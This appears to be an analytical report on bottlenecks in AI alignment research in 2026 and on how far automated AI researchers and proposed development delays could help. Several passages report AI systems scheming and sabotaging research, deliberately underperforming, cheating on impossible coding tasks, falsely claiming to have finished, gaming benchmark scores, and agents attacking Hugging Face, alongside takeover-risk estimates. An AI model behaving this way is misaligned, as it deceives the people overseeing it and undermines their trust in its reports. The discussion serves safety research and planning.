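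If alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years of work in the same proportions, 200 of those years must come from leads, so 40 leads would need five years. Dividing the total by all 400 people gives only two and a half years. If the field doubled by hiring only contributors, that simple estimate would fall to 15 months, but the work would still take five years.

Fixing one shortage also makes something else the limit. With 90 leads, all 360 contributors would be busy and a 91st lead would have no team. Real projects are more flexible, because a good contributor can lead something small and a lead can manage without a fourth helper. A shortage therefore usually slows work rather than stopping it.

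The best test of which input is scarce is how much organisations would pay for one more unit of each. In the example, they would offer high salaries to compete for leads and turn contributors away. Money is short if funders run out and have to reject good proposals, but if they have money left unspent, something else is limiting progress. Most of the available evidence is weaker, and much of it comes from interested parties. For example, training programmes report a shortage of trained people, and funders report a shortage of grantmaking staff.

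### Money

Donors gave around $9 million for AI safety in 2017 and under $5 billion in total across all years to mid-2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

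Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The grantmaker's value therefore comes from getting the money spent sooner, and is less than the full $30 million. If a year's delay made the money 20 per cent less useful, the grantmaker would save the equivalent of $6 million.

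The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to make good use of an extra $10 million each. Muehlhauser answered that such groups might be looking for other donors, might use the money less well than Coefficient Giving requires, or might be waiting for someone to assess them. Only the last case is a shortage of grantmakers. A worthwhile project that falls below the funder's standard is simply short of money.

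The best public evidence on rejected proposals comes from the UK's Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results of its first round:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | over 800, from 466 institutions |
| Shortlisted | 101 |
| Funded | 60, with £27 million available |

Most applications failed at the first stage, where the institute judged relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, so the low overall success rate does little to show whether money was the limit. The 41 proposals that were shortlisted but not funded are better evidence. Funding them all at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million (roughly $25 million), though some may have been rejected for quality. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's £5.6 million contribution increased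 the number of already vetted, high-quality projects the fund could support. The extra money therefore did lead to more research, about 12 projects at the average grant.

In February, the UK AI Security Institute expected to open another funding round in the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but gave no reason. Geoffrey Irving and other members of the team that ran the fund have joined the new research organisation Resolution, so the institute may have lacked staff rather than money, but this is a guess.

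Some groups can also be short of money while a large funder has plenty. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* calls total funding too low and says Coefficient Giving can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it makes with its main donor's money. One reason may be that Coefficient Giving avoids whole categories of project, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring. The review estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money, so a group it can't support has few alternatives.

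### People

The example with leads and contributors follows Ryan Kidd of MATS, who argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that a shortage of good research leads was the main thing preventing the field from pursuing more projects at once. He said contributors were easier to find because training courses could teach machine learning without using up alignment researchers' time. He wrote that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train more research managers, and that MIRI, after a long pause in hiring, took on five people as soon as one new lead arrived.

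Later surveys mostly support his view, although each asked a slightly different question. The earliest is MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). Others include 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), MATS's interviews from late 2025, and BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

| Survey | Sample | Most needed or hardest to find |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 31 interviews | People to run experiments; at groups of 10 to 30 staff, managers and communicators |
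| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 38 leaders of organisations | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know AI |
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 interviews | Senior researchers who can supervise others |
| BlueDot | More than 10 hiring managers | People who can lead work independently |

The 80,000 Hours list contains no researchers, partly because it covers policy as well as technical work. It does include chiefs of staff, and an organisation that lacks them can be unable to grow even if it has good leads. Research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their work, are also scarce, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

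The field has plenty of beginners. The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, about three times the number of the field's technical staff, even though many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. If 1,000 of these fellows wanted technical jobs and each lead could supervise four, the field would need 250 more leads.

A common complaint, made by a reader under Muehlhauser's post, is that organisations keep announcing a shortage of people and then reject nearly everyone who applies. Both can be true if organisations are short of research leads and most applicants would need a lead to supervise them. Some rejections have a different cause: MATS found that some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

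Evidence on pay also suggests a shortage of talented people. Coefficient Giving now offers grantees bigger salary budgets. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new organisations, describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress" and includes a bounty for referring a successful founder. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders, and nobody seems to have published figures comparing the pay of leads and contributors.

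The largest grant in the field is only partly guaranteed. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, which shows that the funder was unsure about both. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It pays well above the usual nonprofit rates but won't match the equity that AI companies offer. Its first members came from the UK institute and another alignment group, Timaeus, so part of the money's effect so far has been to bring together people who already worked on alignment. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring.

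### Ideas

Soares and Yudkowsky think the field lacks the concepts it needs. Resolution makes the milder claim that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental. It adds that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their largest models.

Salaries can't show whether this claim is true, because employers pay people to carry out research plans they already have and can't offer a salary for a plan that doesn't exist. When MATS asked organisations in late 2025 what kind of people they wanted, most wanted people to run experiments within existing plans. MATS suspected that people who start new lines of research might be worth more to the field.

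The Alignment Project's grants are some evidence against an extreme shortage of ideas. One group is building an AI system that proposes hypotheses and a separate system that checks them. A team of economists is applying the theory of incentives to AI. Two Stanford physicists are working on a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict. These projects have little in common, so they probably won't all fail for the same reason, though a critic could still think they all avoid the hard part of alignment.

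The claim is testable only if the critic says in advance what counts as the hard part. One standard could be that a method must give a reason to expect good behaviour in situations nobody can test beforehand. Judges could then apply the standard to all 800 applications without knowing which had won, though nobody has published such an exercise. If 80 passed and rested on different assumptions, the field would be short of money or people to pursue its ideas. If only two or three passed, the critic would have a strong case.

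Coefficient Giving has already started a slower test by approving $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. If these mathematicians produce approaches that established researchers take up, then ideas were scarce partly because too few people were looking for them. If they struggle to find a useful question, that would support Soares's view.

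### Computing power

The large AI companies don't appear to publish how much of their computing power goes to alignment research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including their technical safety research and their support for outside researchers, but none of the indicators is the share of computing power used for safety. Neither of OpenAI's two figures of 20 per cent shows how much it uses for alignment research, because one was only a promise and the other is for monitoring, which is safety work but not research.

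*How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the safety share of companies' research by using an AI model to sort the titles of their publications into safety and other work. It warns that Google DeepMind isn't directly comparable with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is different from featuring a post on a company's front page. Counting titles also gives a short theoretical paper the same weight as an experiment on thousands of chips.

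Even a small share of a leading AI company's computing power would be a lot by the standards of outside researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it split its 2025 use roughly evenly between research and serving customers. One per cent of the research half would be about 8,700 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $150 million a year, nearly as much as Resolution's entire grant. The Alignment Project's largest awards were £1 million, enough to rent about 76 chips for a year at the same price.

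Some programmes offer outside researchers more than money. The Alignment Project can also provide cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellows programme provides computing power, funding and mentors.

Whether 76 chips are enough depends on the work. A mathematician may need almost none, and many experiments on how neural networks represent information use small models. But researchers cannot repeat the training of a frontier model with one thing changed using only 76 chips. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, which suggests that many weren't asking for as much as they could use. They may not have felt short of compute, or they may have planned only experiments they thought someone would fund.

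### Access to models

Money can't always buy the model a researcher wants to study. The necessary access depends on the experiment:

| Access | What it allows | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answers, through a paid service | Tests of behaviour | Almost anyone |
| The weights (the numbers set by training) of an open model | Study of its internal workings, retraining | Anyone with enough chips |
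| A frontier company's weights, training data and methods | Finding out how a trait arose, changing the main training process | Mostly company staff |
| An unreleased frontier model | Tests before release | Company staff and selected outside testers |

The UK institute says it has priority access to top models. Independent groups sometimes get more access than usual after an incident, as when Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Most outsiders have to use open models or public services, and OpenAI agrees that they often have difficulty doing work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power.

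Some alignment work is almost impossible outside an AI company. For example, a change that makes a commercial model more honest must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and only people with access to the company's full training system can check this. According to MATS, companies usually give this work to engineers they already employ, so a thousand more graduates from outside fellowships would do little to help here.

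Access to the newest models has become less certain in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of the model's June release, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Resolution expects companies to demand strong security before sharing their best models, and thinks they may sometimes have no right to share them. One reason it gives for being large is that it can spread the cost of that security over many projects. Security specialists are also in demand. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills.

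Some experienced researchers consider independence worth more than access to models, at least for theoretical work. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies, though they knew that joining one would have made access easier. They wanted to be free to speak publicly if alignment turned out to be very hard, and they feared being drawn into the same few approaches as everybody else.

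### Different shortages for different work

The evidence doesn't support one answer for the whole field. These are the most likely constraints in 2026:

| Type of work | Probable constraint | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| University research | Money | OpenAI's grant paid for more projects that reviewers had already approved |
| Experiments at nonprofits | Leads and managers | Surveys of employers |
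| New organisations | Founders and grantmakers | The referral bounty and Muehlhauser's estimate |
| Changes to how frontier models are trained | Access | Only company staff can test them fully |
| Methods for superintelligence | Possibly ideas | Expert opinion, with no good test yet |

The entry for university research is based on a single call, and a few large grants could make it out of date within months. The field changed that quickly between 2025 and 2026. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025, Irving called alignment one of the most "under-resourced" challenges of the time. A year later his organisation had $160 million and was worried about whom to hire. The whole field had $9 million in 2017, too little for a shortage of grantmakers to seem likely.

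More money may be coming. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly listed. If 2 per cent of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $740 million a year. Much of it would go unspent until there were more people to assess and lead projects.

AI systems that write code are also changing what the field is short of. In the example with 40 leads, suppose these systems do three-quarters of the contributors' work, so that each project needs one lead and one contributor. The field could then run its 40 projects with 40 contributors instead of 160, but it could run more projects only if the systems also saved the leads time. If each lead could run two projects, the field could run 80.

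In MATS's interviews, some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years. Experienced engineers got much more out of new coding tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, whereas beginners often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer junior programmers within two to five years, and most technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These forecasts deserve some caution because MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the ones in its 2024 report were. If employers do stop hiring beginners, they will also stop training the people who would have become leads.

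AI tools that automate research could make money a limiting factor again. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which would require paying for very large amounts of AI-generated reasoning. It originally aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, and said it would prepare to raise at least ten times as much if automation worked. An organisation that could turn a billion dollars of computing power into useful research would not have to find a thousand people first, but it would still need enough good researchers to tell which results are real.

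## How much time automated researchers could save

In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, alignment could keep up by using automated researchers. He said they might do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Even at 1,000 researcher-years a week, they would need only about three weeks to match all the work the field has done so far.

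### Many copies or one fast system

A year has 52 weeks, so doing 1,000 researcher-years of work in a week would take 52,000 people. An AI company could do the same amount of work with 52,000 copies of a system that works at human speed, or with one system that works 52,000 times as fast. However, running more copies doesn't shorten work that has to happen in sequence.

In Soares's example, the copies would still need 25 years, because adding researchers can't shorten any of the four 25-year pieces. The fast system would finish everything in a week, spending about four hours on each of those pieces.

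Leike seems to have been thinking mainly of copies, since he said that recruiting more AI only takes more chips. In practice, a mixture of more copies and faster work is more likely. A thousand copies that each work 52 times as fast as a person would also supply 1,000 researcher-years a week, and they would cut Soares's 25-year pieces to about six months.

Trammell expects copies to be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and the copies can share code and experiment logs. He thinks this could bring a large one-time gain. But a million automated researchers would still need a million useful things to do and a way to combine the results.

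### The work that stays slow

A fast system saves less time if people still do part of the work. Amdahl's law, mentioned earlier in connection with Soares, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of working time that machines take over, and *s* is how many times faster they do that share. Suppose a project takes 100 days and machines take over 95 of them. If they work ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days. If they work infinitely fast, it still takes five days, so the speed-up can't exceed 20 times.

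| Share automated | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

For one person to complete 1,000 researcher-years of work in a week, machines would have to do more than 99.998 per cent of it, leaving the person about two minutes for each researcher-year. Leike had a lower target of automating 99 or 99.9 per cent of tasks. If that made each of the field's 730 or so technical staff 100 times as productive, they would together produce about 1,400 researcher-years a week, which is consistent with his claim about total effort. But if each step in a chain still required 1 per cent of its original human work, the chain would go only 100 times as fast, and the last 1 per cent of tasks might take far more than 1 per cent of the time.

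Experiments are one part of research that could stay slow. Leike pointed out that large pretraining runs usually take a few months. If a one-year project includes two three-month runs, and the second depends on the first, the project takes at least six months however fast the researchers think. Buying more chips would let them run more experiments at once but wouldn't shorten this sequence. Better researchers might choose their experiments well enough to need only one run, which would raise the maximum speedup from two times to four.

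Human checking also limits how much time automated researchers could save. Suppose an experiment used to take a person 100 hours, and a machine now does it almost instantly, but someone spends five hours checking the result. The speed-up is then at most 20-fold. If only one result in four is usable, people spend 20 hours checking for each usable result, and the limit falls to 5-fold.

Anthropic has already had this problem with software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which Anthropic calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time and Claude does 80 per cent of the writing instantly, the engineer gets at most 1.7 times as much done. Any extra time spent reviewing reduces that gain.

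Somebody also has to decide which questions matter. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the engineering side of research anyway, so he wanted his team to automate the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve human supervision of AI. He hoped to split this into small tasks, for example by giving a system a finished paper and asking what to try next. Filan objected that nobody can answer that well without a view of the whole problem. Leike replied that researchers could describe their broader goals to the system and then judge whether its suggestion looked better than their own. That could work, but it would require a person at every step.

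### Carlsmith's case for automation

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people will probably need automated alignment research despite these limits. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work. If AI systems start to speed up their own development, there may be very little time to do it, and human researchers are slow and scarce. People won't finish the work alone unless the problem turns out to be easy or the world holds back AI development for a long time.

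Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves. He now considers that the wrong question, because people could aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike). This is the modest target described at the start, an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify.

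One objection is that nearly all the difficulty lies in building an automated researcher that people can trust. A system creative enough to do the research, and expert in how AI systems deceive people, might already be dangerous, and making it trustworthy might leave few problems for it to solve. Leike called this an empirical question. He expected superintelligence to bring new problems, since people would have to trust it with every kind of task and would want stronger evidence than a set of tests. Carlsmith also expects new problems at that level. He admits that building a machine to help isn't always quicker than doing the work yourself, as with folding laundry, but thinks alignment is hard enough for the help to be worth it.

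His plan could fail in several ways:

- The AI systems could be scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue power. They might then sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly.
- Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few examples of excellent research to train on and too few experts to judge new work.
- Developers might not do the tedious work of building tools and training methods for this particular job.
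- People might be unable to tell good research from bad.
- A developer might get trustworthy automated researchers and then give them too little time or computing power.
- Research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough, however much of it there is.

Carlsmith considers the shortage of time and resources extremely serious and has no clever answer to it. He thinks that even if automation works, rushing the research while AI capabilities increase very rapidly would be very dangerous, so extra time would still be very valuable. He still thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, because he finds the alternatives no more comforting. These include a long worldwide pause and copying human brains into computers so that the copies can do the research.

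### Research that people can and can't check

Carlsmith thinks the easiest alignment research to automate is work measured by a score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. Much of the rest resembles biology or physics, where researchers must interpret experiments but can run new ones to test their interpretations, and scientists have a good record of judging such work. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include working out how an AI system might become dangerous before anyone can test it, and deciding whether a collection of evidence shows that a system is safe. Philosophers and political thinkers have argued about similar questions for centuries without settling many of them.

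He suggests automating the experimental work first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise other AI systems and see what goes on inside them, and the results would help people judge automated conceptual work. He also expects that companies, for commercial reasons, will work hard on judging AI output, since business strategies and proposed cancer treatments are similarly hard to evaluate. But he warns that their solutions could arrive too late for alignment.

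Leike relied on the more general principle that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. An AI assistant can make judging easier still by pointing out flaws. To test whether the assistant reports the flaws it can detect, researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a good answer. They train one version of the model to tell the good answer from the flawed one and ask another version to write a critique. If the first usually spots the flaw but the second seldom mentions it, the model can detect problems that it isn't reporting.

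Filan wondered whether an assistant trained this way might learn to write criticisms that merely sound convincing. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out. He proposed training a deceptive model to see whether the supervision would catch it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that plans like Carlsmith's could make a dangerous system look safe even if none of the automated researchers is scheming. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those people miss. Some may be mistakes no human would make. For instance, an agent testing whether a model schemes might put the word "scheming" in the test's file name, where the model can see it.

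Mistakes could also arise in combining the evidence from different studies. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Thousands of studies by copies of one model could share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

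Scientists normally find such mistakes later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a mistaken safety assessment leads a developer to release a dangerous system, the correction may come too late. They also cite tests in which current models misreported their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. People catch many such errors fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as the tasks get harder.

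Carlsmith agrees that someone has to turn the evidence into an overall judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of this themselves for the first trustworthy systems. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about the systems that follow, because each generation of AI will help judge whether its successor is safe, and an early mistake could pass to later generations.

### What AI systems have done so far

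AI systems can already repeat other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The best systems scored about 20 per cent in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later.

AI agents have also beaten researchers at improving a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave agents a version of the problem Superalignment studied in 2023, which is to train a strong model with only a weak one to supervise it. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five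 days, for about $18,000.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to other settings. Of the two methods the authors tried on new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other failed on coding. When they adapted one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, it made no measurable difference. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the authors had predicted. In one, they worked out the correct answer by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up.

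In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems, covering ten kinds of misbehaviour such as deception, flattery and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and read one another's results. Chen et al. rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

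The best methods closed between 26 per cent (flattery) and 96 per cent (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using the model cost about $4 per agent per hour, so 48 hours with five agents cost less than $1,000 for each kind of misbehaviour, not counting the chips used for training.

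Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten kinds. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 per cent, but the best human ideas closed more than half of that gap.

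The study shows that agents can try many reasonable ideas cheaply, but the 6.4 hours exclude the time people spent choosing the problems and thoroughly checking the benchmarks before the agents started. Wen and colleagues concluded from their experiment that designing good tests was becoming the main limit on alignment research.

A smaller experiment in the August study is closer to what Leike and Carlsmith have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The result covers only those ten kinds, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

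The agents in both studies tended to converge on similar approaches, so thousands of copies may not explore thousands of different ideas. When Wen and colleagues let their nine agents choose freely, most soon settled on a few approaches, and they made faster progress when each started in a different direction. In the August study, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery had the same basic design. The similarity didn't seem to lower the scores, but it would matter more for a problem where the usual approach doesn't work.

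Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper answering it. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and gave them overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

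The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and they never got a favourable review in dozens of rounds. They also spent less than half of their model budget. Their work received two rejections, and running the agents a hundred times faster would probably not have changed that outcome.

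Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. For now, the contrast with the August study is the best evidence that judgement is among the parts of research that stay slow.

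AI companies make larger claims about their own work, and outsiders can rarely check them. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this contribution.

### If capabilities research speeds up too

The same tools can speed up the work of making AI more capable. Suppose that, at today's pace, superintelligence is ten years away and alignment needs another 20 years. Automation then makes capabilities research five times as fast:

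| Alignment speed-up | Superintelligence arrives in | Alignment is finished in | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 years | 4 years | 50% |
| 2 times | 2 years | 10 years | 20% |
| 15 times | 2 years | 1 year 4 months | all of it |

Without any automation, the field would also have done 50 per cent of the work when superintelligence arrived, so speeding up alignment and capabilities equally changes the dates but not the share of work done. If alignment becomes only twice as fast, the field will have done less of the work by then than it would have without automation. If alignment becomes 15 times as fast, the work is finished eight months early. Alignment finishes in time only if its speed-up divided by the capabilities speed-up is at least the time alignment needs divided by the time available, which is 2 in this example.

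Leike expected alignment to gain more because it is the smaller field. Suppose there are 700 alignment researchers and 14,000 capabilities researchers, and each group gets 70,000 automated researchers who are as good as its human ones. The alignment workforce grows to 101 times its size and the capabilities workforce to six times. Progress would speed up by less because some work would be duplicated. If the exponent λ is 0.5, alignment research would go about 10 times faster and capabilities research about 2.4 times faster. If companies instead divide the same 140,000 automated researchers in proportion to the people they already have, both workforces grow to about 10.5 times their size and alignment loses its advantage. That advantage therefore depends heavily on how companies divide their computing power.

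Leike also thought that the months needed to train each new model would leave some time for alignment work. At 1,400 researcher-years a week, automated researchers could do about 18,000 researcher-years of work in three months, six times as much as the field has done so far. This extra research would help most with problems that are easy to divide and don't need large training runs.

The main reason to expect automation to help alignment less than capabilities is that alignment results are harder to check. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, test it and see within hours or days whether it improved. Chen and colleagues warn that the most serious alignment failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so agents couldn't try hundreds of fixes as they did in the study. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Carlsmith replies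 that capabilities research also involves interpreting experiments and choosing directions, so difficulty judging AI output would slow it too.

Safety measures could lower the ratio further. Leike was willing to make an automated alignment researcher less efficient so that people could trust it, because it wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. But it would have to keep up with automated capabilities researchers, whose developers might accept less supervision.

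The ratio also assumes that both kinds of research continue. If a developer stopped making its systems more capable for a year while alignment research continued at five times today's speed, it would complete as much alignment research in that year as it would in five years at today's pace.

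## How long a delay different authors ask for

People who call for AI to slow down hope for roughly a year in which alignment research continues and capabilities stand still. Such a call contains an estimate of the time alignment needs if its author also specifies when the delay starts, how people should use it and how much risk will remain. Recent proposals range from a two-month delay to a halt with no end date. Some of the proposed lengths are estimates of how long anyone could hold AI back, which may be much less time than alignment needs.

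### Amodei's extra year or two

In 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. Dario Amodei didn't sign it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He still thinks it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He says slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

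By September 2026 Amodei himself wanted a slowdown, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. If that is the critical level, the delay would give developers two to five times as long to prepare. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for alignment, interpretability, more testing and running AI companies with fewer mistakes.

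Amodei says a delay of a year or two would already help a lot, but he doesn't say that alignment would then be finished. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

To halve the risk in two years, developers would have to remove 29 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If they removed only 5 per cent a year, a 20 per cent risk would fall to 18 per cent in two years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

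In November Amodei announced a small experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's staff and older models could continue the same research in the meantime.

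### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, each with less political will than the one before:

- In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and get about ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for concentrated safety work.
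- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment, then hands the research over to AI systems in a quick and possibly "janky" way.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D (which is close to the present situation), and 75 per cent under Plan E.

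These lengths describe how much time each level of political will would allow. Greenblatt's ten years are therefore not an estimate of when alignment will be solved, and he still expects a 7 per cent risk after that delay. Under Plan A, far more people would also be working on safety, with far more computing power, so the extra time explains only part of the fall from 45 to 7 per cent. If time explained all of it, each year would remove about 17 per cent of the remaining risk. He advises people to work mainly on improving Plans C and D, where the time available is months or less.

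### Why AI 2040 chose about ten years

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a longer plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the project says it recommends but does not predict. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

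Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed author, explains the choice of length in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He gives four reasons for not waiting much longer:

- The agreement might collapse. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Each side might hide some chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them, and that a secret programme using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive.
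- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so after a few decades a small laboratory might be able to train a dangerous system.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up while people wait.

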